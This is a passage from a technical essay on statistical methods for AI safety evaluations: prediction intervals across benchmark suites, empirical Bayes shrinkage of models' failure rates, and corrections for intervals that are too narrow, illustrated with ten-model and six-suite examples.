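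Their example combined 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks, compared with healthy people. The 95% interval for the average deficit ran from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations. The interval for a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74, so the deficit was clear on average but the next study might find none. In *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, Noma and Schwarzer (2026) give an example with six trials, the same number as the suites above. Intravenous iron reduced the risk for heart-failure patients on average, but all six methods they tried gave an interval for a new trial that included the possibility of no benefit.

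The t interval does worse when the studies are noisy. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. With seven studies and about 71% of the observed variance due to real differences between studies, most methods had average coverage of 80% to 90%, compared with 94% for a bootstrap method. When real differences are small, the estimated between-study variance is often zero, and the interval can then miss most of the population of true effects.

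Mátrai and colleagues also warn against assuming that a 95% prediction interval contains 95% of the true effects. In the seven-study case, at least half of the t-based intervals contained 98% or more of the true effects in the population, while a minority contained far less. So the evaluator shouldn't tell the company that 95% of future suites will give rates below 27.5%. The 95% is an average over many imagined sets of six suites, each followed by a seventh, so her own interval may be much too wide or much too narrow.

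### More prompts or more suites

Six suites say little about how much suites vary. Under the normal model, the standard deviation of 5.93 comes with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 14.6 points. If D is known, the estimate of C + G has a standard error of

(C + G + D) × √(2/(J − 1))

More prompts reduce D but leave everything else in the formula unchanged. Suppose the true C + G is 35.2:

| Suites | Prompts per suite | Standard error of the estimated C + G |
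|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 25.3 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 22.6 |
| 6 | Unlimited | 22.3 |
| 12 | 200 | 17.0 |

Twelve suites of 200 prompts use a fifth as many prompts as six suites of 2,000 and give a clearly better estimate. But building a suite takes more work than adding prompts to one, and an evaluator may not have six more suites worth running.

The limit also applies to the 43% that Hardy and colleagues attribute to benchmarks. They had thousands of models but only six benchmarks. The figure describes those six well but is a rough estimate of the share another six would give.

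Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same limit with language-model judges in place of suites. He collected 350,000 scores that nine judges gave to answers from several dozen systems, to test how reliably the scores separated the systems. The variance of the interaction between system and judge shrinks only as judges are added. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, no number of questions could bring a single judge to the conventional reliability of 0.8. Thirty questions would have been enough with 25 judges, or with five if the panel were limited to current models. The interaction nearly vanished when judges compared two answers side by side, which suggests that much of it came from how judges used the scoring scale. An evaluator who sees a large G in her table should therefore check whether the suites use different graders before concluding that the models have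 different weaknesses.

Rerunning the same tasks can reduce variance only up to a similar limit. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), differences between tasks account for 59% to 95% of a model's score variance on a code benchmark. Rerunning every task, however many times, can remove only the remaining 5% to 41%.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST's distinction between a fixed list of questions and the stock behind it is the same choice of target, one level down. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. They tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). They then fitted generalized linear mixed models, which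 are regressions with random effects that can handle right-or-wrong answers. (Luettgau and colleagues fit similar models by Bayesian methods.)

The usual standard error treats the questions as a random sample, so it is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods, but it makes more assumptions about the questions.

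It also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them, which arises when a model answers the same question inconsistently. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. "Formal Fallacies", a test of logical validity, had less variation between questions and more within them. An evaluator with a fixed budget should add more questions for a task like "Penguins in a Table", whereas repeated runs would help more for "Formal Fallacies".

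Generalized accuracy covers only further questions like those in the benchmark, not a new benchmark, for which the evaluator also needs C and G. In the six-suite example, the average is 11% ± 0.6 if she treats the suites as the complete list of what matters and their prompts as samples, and 11% ± 6.2 if she treats the suites as a sample too.

### Whether safety suites measure one thing

An evaluator can check the random-effects model's prediction that models' true rates on any two suites have a correlation of A/(A + G). The two rates share only u_i, so their covariance across models is A, and the variance on each suite is A + G. The correlation is 0.79 in the table of P, Q and R.

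Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide the data for such a check in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They gave eight safety benchmarks, with a total of 5,255 items, to up to 192 language models. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, estimates each item's difficulty, how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and each test-taker's ability. Here a safe answer counts as correct. They estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. Then, using the 134 models with complete scores, they looked for a few underlying factors that would explain the correlations among the eight abilities.

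One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%, so a single "safety" score loses about half of what distinguishes the models. The paper names the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but treats only the existence of at least two as firmly established.

The correlations also vary far more from pair to pair than the random-effects model allows. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Each correlates at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The average correlation among those three is −0.18. The random-effects model can't produce a negative average, because A is a variance. Over all eight benchmarks the average is 0.10, which would make G nine times as large as A. A model's results on seven of these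 benchmarks would then be of little use for predicting its rate on the eighth.

Much of this comes from mixing benchmarks with opposite goals. OR-Bench-Hard measures refusals of harmless requests, which aren't unsafe behavior, so an evaluator who counts only unsafe behavior would leave it out. The average correlation within a cluster of five harm benchmarks is 0.57, high enough to make some pooling worthwhile. But a benchmark's stated purpose doesn't reliably show which group it belongs in. Do-Not-Answer also tests refusal of harmful requests, yet it fell into the truthfulness factor along with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The two benchmarks that define the contextual harm factor are also the only two that score answers by string matching, so that factor may partly reflect the grading method.

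### Suites as draws from a population

One objection to treating benchmarks as random effects is that nobody draws safety suites at random from a list of possible suites. Higgins and colleagues answer the same objection about medical studies with a weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that the analyst has no advance reason to expect one effect to be larger than another. The ten-model example relied on the same condition. Exchangeability can be a reasonable judgment even though researchers design each study in light of earlier ones.

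It often isn't reasonable to treat safety suites as exchangeable. If the seventh suite consists of jailbreaks and the first six consist of plain requests, the evaluator expects a higher failure rate before she runs it. She also expects one if the suite's writers built it because models had begun to pass the older suites. She can include the known difference in a regression and treat only the remaining deviations as exchangeable, but six suites are too few to estimate the effects of many covariates. A wider interval also doesn't help if a developer publishes only the suites on which its model did well.

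Similarity among the suites already run makes the prediction interval too narrow in a less obvious way. Suppose a common style of prompt accounts for half of the variance of the six suites' effects, and the seventh suite comes from an unrelated team. The six rates then lie closer together than rates from independent suites would, so the estimated standard deviation is too small. Their mean is also less accurate than it appears. Under these assumptions, the coverage of the t interval falls from 95% to about 82%. Two suites as similar as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench provide little more information than one of them alone.

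The shape of the distribution of true effects seems to matter less. When Mátrai and colleagues drew true effects from skewed or two-peaked distributions, average coverage stayed close to what it was with a normal distribution.

An evaluator can also avoid assuming an imaginary population of suites. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses an operational profile, a software engineering term for a list of the kinds of task users bring to a system and how often each occurs. The method pools information among related subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++, but treats broad domains such as law and coding as independent. It then weights each failure rate by how often that kind of task occurs.

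The weights can matter more than the sampling noise. If half of the six-suite model's work resembled the suite with the 4% rate, and the other five shared the rest equally, its overall rate would be 8.2%. If half resembled the suite with the 20% rate, it would be 14.6%. Either figure would have an interval of less than one point on each side, because the interval no longer includes the suite variance. But the evaluator must now know the profile and have a suite for every important kind of use. This is feasible for ordinary customers' use, since a developer can count their requests, but much harder for attackers, who change their requests when the old ones stop working.

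## Why the plugged-in interval is too narrow

If the evaluator knew μ and A, the shrunken rate would have a mean squared error of (1 − B)D, and an interval of plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that error would contain the true rate 95% of the time. She doesn't know them, so she plugs in her estimates. For Model 10, the formula gives 0.623 × 4.5 = 2.80, whose square root is 1.67. The plug-in interval is therefore 13.4 ± 3.3, or 10.1% to 16.7%, compared with ± 4.2 for the direct interval.

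The lower end of the interval is just above the pooled mean of 10%, so the evaluator could report that Model 10 is worse than the average model. But the interval should be wider, and widening it even slightly would bring 10% inside it. The statistician David Cox proposed intervals of this kind in 1975, and Yoshimori and Lahiri note that he already recognized the problem with their coverage.

Standard software uses the same shortcut. According to *The HPLMIXED Procedure*, the manual page for a widely used SAS program, the estimated variances are "simply substituted" into the formula for known variances. That formula allows for error in the pooled mean but not in A. The developers of JMP, another statistics package, say they leave out the correction for shrunken estimates because it can take a lot of computing and memory when there are many groups, though it would take little of either for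 ten models.

### Error in the pooled mean

In 1985 the statistician David Harville analyzed prediction under four states of knowledge, from complete to none, and split the prediction error into parts, each due to one missing piece of information. The same approach works for the ten models.

With nothing missing, the mean squared error is

g1 = AD/(A + D)

This equals (1 − B)D, which is 2.80 for the ten models. It would remain even if we knew the population perfectly, because 200 prompts can't determine a model's rate exactly.

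Now suppose that the evaluator knows A but has to estimate μ by the average of the observed rates. That average has variance (A + D)/m. The shrunken estimate gives it the weight B, so its error adds B² times this variance to the mean squared error:

g2 = B²(A + D)/m = D²/(m(A + D))

The two parts add because, with known μ and A, the error of the best estimate is independent of all the observed rates and therefore of their average. For the ten models, g2 is 20.25/119.4 = 0.17, which is small because all ten contribute to the average. g2 can be much larger when the evaluator shrinks toward a regression and a model has unusual covariates, because that model's predicted rate is then less certain.

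### Error in the between-group variance

Next, the evaluator has to estimate A as well. Write Â and B̂ for the estimates, and split the error of the EBLUP into two parts:

EBLUP − θ_i = (BLUP − θ_i) + (EBLUP − BLUP)

The BLUP here uses the true A and the estimated mean, so its mean squared error is g1 + g2. Squaring the sum and averaging gives the mean square of each part, plus twice the average of their product. Raghu Kackar and Harville showed in the early 1980s that this last average is zero under fairly general conditions, which leaves

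MSE of EBLUP = MSE of BLUP + average of (EBLUP − BLUP)²

The reason is easiest to see with equal sampling variances, where

EBLUP − BLUP = (B − B̂)(y_i − ȳ)

Both factors depend only on differences among the observed rates, so adding one percentage point to every rate would change neither factor. The BLUP's error is uncorrelated with all of these differences because, as in Robinson's argument, it is uncorrelated with any linear combination of the data that has expected value zero.

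B̂ is not a linear function of the data, so being uncorrelated isn't quite enough. But if the true rates and the sampling errors are normal, uncorrelated linear combinations of them are also independent. The BLUP's error then averages zero whatever the differences are, and so does its product with anything calculated from the differences. Eaton proves a general version of this result in *The Gauss-Markov Theorem in Multivariate Analysis* and extends it to elliptical distributions, which include the normal and some heavier-tailed distributions with the same kind of symmetry.

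Das, Jiang and Rao (2004), in *Mean Squared Error of Empirical Predictor*, state the other conditions. The estimate of A must stay the same when the analyst shifts the data in any way that the regression would absorb, such as by adding a constant, and when she reverses the sign of every observation. The method of moments, maximum likelihood and REML all meet both conditions.

It remains to work out how far apart the EBLUP and the BLUP usually are. When A rises by a small amount, B falls by D/(A + D)² times that amount. So, roughly,

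EBLUP − BLUP ≈ (Â − A) × D/(A + D)² × (y_i − ȳ)

For a large number of groups, the average square of Â − A is 2(A + D)²/m, and the average square of y_i − ȳ is A + D. Multiplying the squares gives

g3 = 2D²/(m(A + D))

This is 0.34 for the ten models, exactly twice g2. It is small given how uncertain A is, because an error in A affects a model's estimate only through the weight on the pooled mean, and that weight makes little difference for models near the mean. The estimate of A is 7.44, with a standard error of 11.94 × √(2/9) = 5.6, so the true A could easily be 2 or 15.

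It matters more for Model 10. Morris and Tang (2011), in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization*, give a Bayesian formula in which the uncertainty about B adds

variance of B × (y_i − μ)²

to the variance of a model's rate. With the approximations above, the variance of B is about 2B²/m = 0.028. Model 10 is 5.5 points from the mean, so the extra variance is about 0.86, or two and a half times g3. For Model 5, half a point from the mean, it is less than 0.01. So g3 is an average over the models, and it understates the problem for the one that the company is most worried about.

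### Why g1 itself comes out too low

The true mean squared error is therefore about g1 + g2 + g3, and an evaluator who reports only g1 leaves out the last two terms. She also has to estimate g1 from Â, and that estimate is too low on average even when Â is right on average.

An estimate that keeps a fixed share w of the observed deviation has a mean squared error of w²D + (1 − w)²A, which is a straight line in A for any given w. The best w gives the lowest error, so g1 at each value of A is the height of the lowest line there. A curve formed this way is always concave (it bends downward), and an average of points on a concave curve lies below the curve. Eaton uses this argument for the general case.

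Equal and opposite errors in Â don't cancel in the plugged-in g1. If Â is one standard error above the true value of 7.44, at 13.1, the plugged-in g1 is 3.35, which is 0.54 too high. If Â is one standard error below, at 1.8, the plugged-in g1 is 1.29, which is 1.51 too low.

The usual approximation for this bias is half the second derivative of g1 times the variance of Â. The second derivative is −2D²/(A + D)³, so the bias is

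−D²/(A + D)³ × 2(A + D)²/m = −2D²/(m(A + D)) = −g3

(The earlier overstatement of B by a factor of 9/7 is the same bias, since g1 = D(1 − B).) So the evaluator leaves out g3 twice, once by ignoring the error in Â and once by calculating g1 from Â.

| Quantity | Formula with equal D | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | AD/(A + D) | 2.80 |
| g2 | D²/(m(A + D)) | 0.17 |
| g3 | 2D²/(m(A + D)) | 0.34 |
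| True MSE | g1 + g2 + g3 | 3.31 |
| Average plugged-in g1 | g1 − g3 | 2.47 |
| Average omission | g2 + 2g3 | 0.85 |

If the true A is 7.44, the plug-in variance is on average about a quarter too small. Software that includes g2 still omits 2g3, which is 0.68 in this case.

Das and colleagues give an example of what can depend on such variances. The US government was distributing more than $7 billion a year based on EBLUP estimates of how many school-age children in each county and school district lived in poverty.

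### The standardized error isn't normal

Even if the variance estimate were right on average, the interval would still be somewhat too narrow. The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the error divided by its standard error follows a standard normal distribution. But the evaluator divides by an estimated standard error, which varies from one data set to the next, so the ratio has heavier tails than the normal distribution.

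Low estimates of A cause most of the undercoverage. If A is really 7.44 but Â comes out at 2, the half-width of the interval is only 2.3 points. The estimated failure rates are also less accurate, because shrinkage moves each one 69% of the way to the mean when 38% would have been right. In data sets like this, the interval contains the true rate only about 78% of the time. If Â comes out at 13 instead, the half-width is 3.6 points and coverage is about 95%, so high estimates make up for almost none of the coverage lost to low ones.

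The t distribution solved a similar problem in the six-suite example because sampling noise was negligible. The ratio of the error to its estimated standard error therefore had the same distribution whatever the true variance was. Statisticians call such a ratio a pivot. Chatterjee, Lahiri and Li (2008), in *Parametric bootstrap approximation to the distribution of EBLUP and related prediction intervals*, point out that the standardized error of the EBLUP isn't a pivot. Its distribution depends on the unknown A, so no single multiplier from a table can replace 1.96 for every population of models.

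### How much coverage is lost

Yoshimori and Lahiri worked out the effect of all this on coverage. Their first theorem is an expansion, meaning a formula that becomes accurate as the number of groups grows, and it allows for unequal sampling variances and a regression. When every D is the same, the groups share a common mean and the evaluator estimates A by REML, it reduces to

coverage ≈ 0.95 − (0.1145/m)(5r + 2.42r²)

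where r = D/A is the ratio of sampling noise to real differences. (The 0.1145 is 1.96 times the height of the normal curve at 1.96, and the 2.42 is (1 + 1.96²)/2.)

The two terms in the second bracket correspond to the two faults. The 5r accounts for the missing variance, because the average omission, g2 + 2g3, is 5r/m times g1. The 2.42r² accounts for the random variation in the interval's width, so adding the missing variance still leaves coverage slightly too low.

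For the ten models, r is 4.5/7.44 = 0.60, and the formula gives about 90.5%. The missing variance accounts for 3.5 points of the loss, and the varying width accounts for 1.0.

That figure is too optimistic for so few models. When all the D are equal, we can calculate the coverage without the expansion. Because the BLUP's error is independent of Â, we can work out how often the interval contains the true rate for each possible value of Â, then average over the known distribution of Â. For the ten models this gives about 84%, so the interval misses the true rate about three times as often as it should.

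| Groups | r | Expansion | Direct calculation | Chance that Â is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 90.5% | 84% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 92.8% | 91% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 0.6 | 94.1% | 94% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 2 | 72.5% | 64% | 26% |
| 20 | 2 | 83.7% | 75% | 14% |
| 50 | 2 | 90.5% | 87% | 4% |

With 60 prompts per model instead of 200, the evaluator would get an r of about 2. She would then need far more than 50 models to bring the plug-in interval's coverage close to 95%. The shrunken intervals are least trustworthy when r is large, which is also when the direct estimates are nearly useless and shrinkage helps most.

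The last column suggests when the expansion is unreliable. The expansion assumes that Â is scattered fairly narrowly around the true value, so it doesn't account for many estimates being exactly zero. With 50 groups and r = 0.6, almost no estimates are zero and the expansion is accurate. With ten groups it fails badly, and beyond r = 4.9 it gives a negative coverage. Morris and Tang warn that nominal 95% intervals from maximum likelihood or REML may have true coverage of 50% to 80%, which is consistent with the lower rows of the table.

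All of these figures assume that true rates are normally distributed and that D is known exactly.

### Simulations with unequal noise

Groups in a real evaluation rarely all have the same sampling variance. Yoshimori and Lahiri ran 10,000 simulations of 15 groups in sets of three, with a common mean and a true A of 1. In one design, the sampling variances ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the plug-in interval with REML covered the true value 90.4% of the time for the noisiest groups and 92.1% for the least noisy. The expansion with a typical r of 0.5 would give 92.6%, which is again slightly too high.

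In the other design, three groups had a sampling variance of 4 and the rest had 0.6 or less. Coverage ranged from 88.1% for the three noisy groups to 93.1% for the most precisely measured ones. The noisy groups' intervals averaged 3.3 units long, compared with 7.8 for the direct interval. Shrinkage therefore cut the length by more than half, which was too much to maintain the intended coverage.

They also tested the effect of leverage, a measure of how unusual a group's covariates are. With a common mean and 15 groups, each group's leverage is 1/15, or about 0.07. For this test, they used a regression on one covariate and gave one group a sampling variance of 10, while the other 14 had almost no noise.

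| Leverage of the noisy group | Plug-in coverage | Average length | Average length of direct interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 92.2% | 3.7 | 12.4 |
| 0.22 | 89.7% | 3.7 | 12.4 |
| 0.39 | 85.3% | 3.6 | 12.4 |

The first row's result is good even though the noisy group has r = 10, because the other 14 groups are measured precisely enough to determine A fairly well. The expansion doesn't apply here because it assumes a common r. The overall noise across the groups matters most, because it limits how well the evaluator can estimate A.

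The low coverage in the last row comes mainly from g2. The general formula gives a g1 of 0.91 for the noisy group in every row, while g2 rises from 0.06 at the lowest leverage to 0.50 at the highest. The plug-in interval leaves out g2, so it stays about the same length. An evaluator who shrinks estimates toward a regression on model size could have this problem with a single very large model tested on only a few prompts, because the regression line is least certain at the ends.

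Chatterjee and colleagues ran similar simulations with 15 groups and found lower plug-in coverage, between 82.9% and 89.7%. This is probably partly because they estimated A by a method of moments, which gives noisy groups more influence than REML does. At least one set of their figures is suspect, though. Their second design doubles all the variances of the first, which only changes the units and shouldn't affect coverage, yet coverage for one set of groups dropped from 89.7% to 83.0%.

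### When the estimated variance is zero

The plug-in interval fails completely when the observed rates vary less than expected from sampling noise alone. Suppose the ten models had failed 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 26 of their 200 prompts. The rates would run from 7% to 13%, with the same mean of 10%. The squared deviations add up to 33, and dividing by 9 gives a variance of 3.67. This is below the sampling variance of 4.5, so Â is zero.

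Every model then gets an estimated rate of exactly 10%, and since g1 is also zero, each interval has zero width. Taken literally, this output means that the model with 26 failures and the model with 14 are equally safe, and that the evaluator knows their common failure rate with certainty. Morris and Tang note that an unwary analyst would assert this with arbitrarily high confidence.

Software that includes g2 gives a less absurd interval. With B̂ = 1, g2 is 4.5/10 = 0.45, so every model gets the complete-pooling interval of 10 ± 1.3.

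But an estimate of zero means only that the test couldn't detect any differences between the models, not that they share one rate. Under the normal model, the 95% confidence interval for A, calculated from the sum of squares, runs from zero to 7.7. At the upper end, the true rates would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, slightly more than the 2.7 estimated from the original ten models.

With m groups and equal sampling variances, Â is zero when a chi-square variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom falls below (m − 1)B. If the original estimates for the ten models were true, Â would be zero in 5.3% of repeated evaluations. These cases alone would bring coverage below 95%, since an interval with no width essentially never contains the true rate.

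The chance that Â is zero rises quickly as the models become more alike. Morris and Tang show that with a known mean and k groups, Â is zero more often than not whenever A is at most 2D/(3k). When the mean is estimated, m − 1 replaces k. For ten models with 200 prompts each, Â would usually be zero, implying no differences between the models, if the true rates had a standard deviation of less than about 0.6 points. They add that such estimates occur in every field. One example is the "eight schools" data on coaching for a college admissions test, which is a standard teaching dataset.

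*Parametric Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Multivariate Fay-Herriot Model* (2020) compares intervals for family incomes, based on a 1979 survey, with census figures for the same year. Fitting the ordinary Fay–Herriot model separately to three income measures gave an A of zero for two of them and a very small A for the third, under both maximum likelihood and REML. The resulting intervals contained the census figures well under 95% of the time. Modeling the three measures together gave longer intervals with reasonable coverage.

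An estimate of A just above zero is nearly as bad as an estimate of exactly zero. If the ten models' squared deviations had added up to 42, Â would have been 0.17 and the software would have given no warning. The plug-in interval for each model would have been ± 0.8 points, less than a fifth of the width of the direct interval. Methods that only prevent an estimate of exactly zero therefore don't solve the problem. A useful correction has to allow for all the values of A that are consistent with the data.

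## Corrections by formula

The plug-in interval is too narrow partly because it leaves out g2, the error in the pooled mean, and twice g3, the error in the estimated between-group variance. The simplest correction adds them back. In 1990 the statisticians N. G. N. Prasad and J. N. K. Rao proposed estimating the mean squared error (MSE) of a shrunken rate by

estimated MSE = g1 + g2 + 2g3

with every term calculated from Â. It needs no inputs beyond those of the plug-in interval. The second g3 offsets the downward bias of the plugged-in g1.

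For the ten models, this gives an MSE of 2.80 + 0.17 + 0.68 = 3.65. The half-width of each interval rises from 3.28 to 3.75 points, and Model 10's interval becomes 9.7% to 17.2%, which now includes the 10% average. Shrinkage also looks less valuable, because a direct estimate would have the same MSE with about 246 prompts per model, rather than the 320 calculated from the uncorrected figure.

When all the sampling variances are equal and the groups share a common mean, the terms combine into

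estimated MSE = D × [1 − (1 − 5/m)B]

With ten groups, the corrected formula gives only half the reduction in MSE that shrinkage would bring if the variances were known. With five groups it gives no reduction, and with fewer than five the corrected interval is wider than the direct one.

### Changing the estimator of A

Prasad and Rao proved their result for the method of moments. *A unified measure of uncertainty of estimated best linear unbiased predictors* (Datta and Lahiri, 2000) extended it to REML and maximum likelihood. Das and colleagues considered that proof incomplete and gave a rigorous one for a wider class of statistical models, which covers tables with several random effects, such as AI models crossed with suites.

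The choice of estimator affects the formula in two ways. One is through g3, which in general is

g3 = D_i²/(A + D_i)³ × variance of Â

When the sampling variances are equal, REML and the method of moments give the same Â and the same g3. Suppose instead that one of the ten models had answered only 20 prompts, so that its sampling variance was 45. For every model, including the nine with 200 prompts each, g3 would be 2.6 times as large under the method of moments as under REML, because the badly measured model has little influence on Â under REML but considerable influence under the method of moments.

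The other is through bias. Maximum likelihood underestimates A, by (A + D)/m on average in the equal-variance case, which makes the plugged-in g1 even lower. The correction subtracts B² times the bias of Â. Since the bias is negative, this adds another g2. For the ten models, maximum likelihood gives an A of 6.25 and an estimated MSE of 3.56 before this step and 3.75 after it.

Das and colleagues also give a version of g3 that depends on how far each model's observed rate is from the pooled mean. For Model 10 it raises g3 from 0.34 to 0.86 and the half-width to 4.25 points, slightly more than the direct interval's 4.16. For Model 5, which is close to the mean, the half-width falls to 3.4.

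### Estimates near zero

The formula gives a usable answer even when Â is zero. When all models have the same sampling variance D, it becomes 5D/m, or 2.25 for ten models. In the data set where the observed rates ran from 7% to 13%, each interval is therefore 10% ± 2.9 percentage points instead of having zero width.

That is probably too wide if the models are alike. If all ten shared one true rate, the MSE would be about 0.74, so the formula would give at least three times the right value. Das and colleagues describe a simulation by Harville and Jeske with only nine groups, where the estimate similarly worked well when A was large enough but could be far too high when A was close to zero. For a safety evaluation, overestimating the MSE is better than underestimating it.

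With unequal sampling variances the error can go in either direction. When Â is zero, the formula for g3 under REML reduces to

g3 = 2/(D_i × Σ 1/D_j²)

This correction is inversely proportional to the group's sampling variance, so the groups with the best data get the largest correction. *Estimating variance of random effects to solve multiple problems simultaneously* (Hirose and Lahiri, 2018) shows the effect in US Census Bureau data on child poverty by state in 1992, for which REML estimates A as zero. California's direct estimate had the smallest sampling variance, 1.88, and the District of Columbia's had the largest, 31.69, but their estimated MSEs after shrinkage were 2.82 and 1.91. Taken at face value, these figures mean that shrinkage made California's estimate worse and left it less accurate than the District's, which was based on the least data.

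### Why a good variance estimate isn't enough

Adding the missing variance makes the estimated MSE nearly unbiased, but doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. Yoshimori and Lahiri cite a proof by Diao and colleagues that an interval with the multiplier 1.96 still has a coverage error of order 1/m, which means that the error only halves when the number of groups doubles. In the equal-variance expansion for the plug-in interval, the Prasad–Rao estimate removes the term in r = D/A but leaves the term in r², which comes from the interval's varying width:

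coverage ≈ 0.95 − 0.277r²/m

For the ten models this gives 94.0% coverage. Averaging over the distribution of Â, which is more reliable with so few groups, gives about 95%, compared with 84% for the plug-in interval. But coverage varies a lot with Â. It is about 97% in data sets where Â is near or moderately above the true value, and only about 85% in the tenth of data sets with the lowest Â.

The results are worse when sampling variances differ. *Non-area-specific adjustment factor for second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval* (Hirose, 2016) reports simulations of 15 groups with one covariate and a small A. In one design, the Prasad–Rao interval covered the true value only 86.8% of the time for a group with a large sampling variance. For a precisely measured group with an unusual covariate, coverage was 97.7%, but the interval was longer on average than the direct one (2.0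 against 1.75). The likely cause, which also distorted California's figure, is that small values of Â give the noisy groups almost no correction.

### Calibrated multipliers

An evaluator can also use the expansion to choose a larger multiplier. Raising 1.96 slightly increases coverage by twice the height of the normal curve at 1.96 times the increase. Setting this equal to the predicted shortfall gives a new multiplier for the plug-in standard error:

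1.96 × [1 + (5r + 2.42r²)/(2m)]

For the ten models the multiplier is 2.34 and the half-width is 3.9 points. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) describes a correction of this type, in which Datta and colleagues moved the endpoints of existing intervals in the equal-variance case. Diao and colleagues calibrate the multiplier that goes with the Prasad–Rao variance. Building on their work, Hirose derives a version that keeps 1.96 and increases the variance instead, replacing the 2 in 2g3 by

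2 + (1 + z²)D_i/(4Â)

where z is 1.96. The half-width is again 3.9. All of these corrections reduce the coverage error to order m^(−3/2), which falls by a factor of 2.8 when the number of groups doubles.

Their weakness is that they divide by the estimate of A. In the earlier case where Â was 0.17, Hirose's larger variance would raise the half-width from the plug-in value of 0.8 points to 10.9, more than two and a half times the direct interval's. The correction is undefined when Â = 0. In Hirose's simulations, the intervals proposed by Diao and colleagues were on average up to 4.6 times as long as the direct interval.

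### Degrees of freedom

The t distribution is the usual remedy for an estimated variance, but it requires a number of degrees of freedom. Franklin Satterthwaite's method, from the 1940s, chooses the number that matches the variance estimate's own variability:

degrees of freedom = 2 × (variance estimate)²/(variance of that estimate)

For the pooled mean of the ten models, this correction gives nine degrees of freedom, the same as for an ordinary average of ten numbers. The multiplier becomes 2.26, and the interval for the mean is 10 ± 2.5 instead of 10 ± 2.1.

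The Kenward–Roger method (1997) adds a step before choosing the degrees of freedom. It corrects the estimated variance of the fixed effects, such as the pooled mean or regression coefficients, for error in the variance components. Das and colleagues note that the method did well in small-sample simulations, but that Kenward and Roger didn't work out the order of the remaining bias. In the ten-model example, it gives the same interval for the mean as Satterthwaite's method.

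An individual model's rate needs a different number, because much of its uncertainty comes from D, which the analysis treats as known. Applying Satterthwaite's formula to g1 gives

degrees of freedom = m(A/D)² = m/r²

The degrees of freedom, ν, are about 27 for the ten models. The multiplier is 2.05, and combined with the Prasad–Rao variance it gives a half-width of 3.9, the same as the calibrated intervals. The half-widths agree because the t multiplier is approximately z[1 + (1 + z²)/(4ν)] when ν is large, and substituting m/r² for ν produces exactly the increase needed to cancel the term in r². This interval has the same weakness as the calibrated intervals. As Â approaches zero, so does ν, and the interval becomes infinitely wide.

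An evaluator might avoid this by using the pooled mean's nine degrees of freedom for every model. Multiplying 1.91 by 2.26 gives a half-width of 4.32 and an interval for Model 10 of 9.1% to 17.8%. Coverage is then about 97%, which is more than needed, and the interval is wider than the direct one. To leading order, m − 1 degrees of freedom is correct only if A equals D. It gives too much coverage when real differences exceed the noise, as they appear to here, and too little when the noise is larger.

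### When shrinkage is still worth having

The corrected interval can be wider than the direct one. With ten models and nine degrees of freedom, shrinkage shortens the interval only if B exceeds about 0.5, meaning that test noise is larger than the real differences between models. With twenty models and nineteen degrees of freedom, a B of 0.16 is enough. So a test of ten models with 200 prompts each is close to the size at which shrinkage stops shortening the interval.

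Shrinkage still improves the estimates, reducing the MSE by 19%, from 4.5 for the direct estimate to 3.65. It also deals with the selection problem that cut the direct interval's coverage to about 78% for the worst-scoring of ten identical models.

For a decision about one model chosen in advance, though, the direct interval is better when it is about as wide as the shrinkage interval, because its coverage holds for that model and not just on average across models. A developer whose model is about to fail a 15% limit could reasonably object to an interval that depends on nine competitors' results, and the evaluator would struggle to justify using it if it was no narrower than the direct one.

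### Keeping the estimated variance above zero

Several of these corrections fail because Â is zero or close to it. Adjusted likelihood changes the estimate itself. Li and Lahiri (2010), in *An adjusted maximum likelihood method for solving small area estimation problems*, multiply the likelihood of A by A and take the value that maximizes the product as the estimate. The product is zero at A = 0 and positive above it, so the estimate can't be zero.

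In the data set with rates from 7% to 13%, ordinary maximum likelihood estimates A as zero, and the adjusted version estimates it as 2.7. With the adjusted estimate, the model with 26 failures has an estimated rate of 11.1% instead of 10%, and even the plug-in interval has a half-width of 2.5 points. Molina, Rao and Datta, in *Adjusted maximum likelihood*, explain why the adjustment appeals to survey statisticians, who often want every direct estimate to keep some weight because it uses a group's own data and doesn't depend on a regression model. Developers would probably want their models' test results to keep some weight for the same reason.

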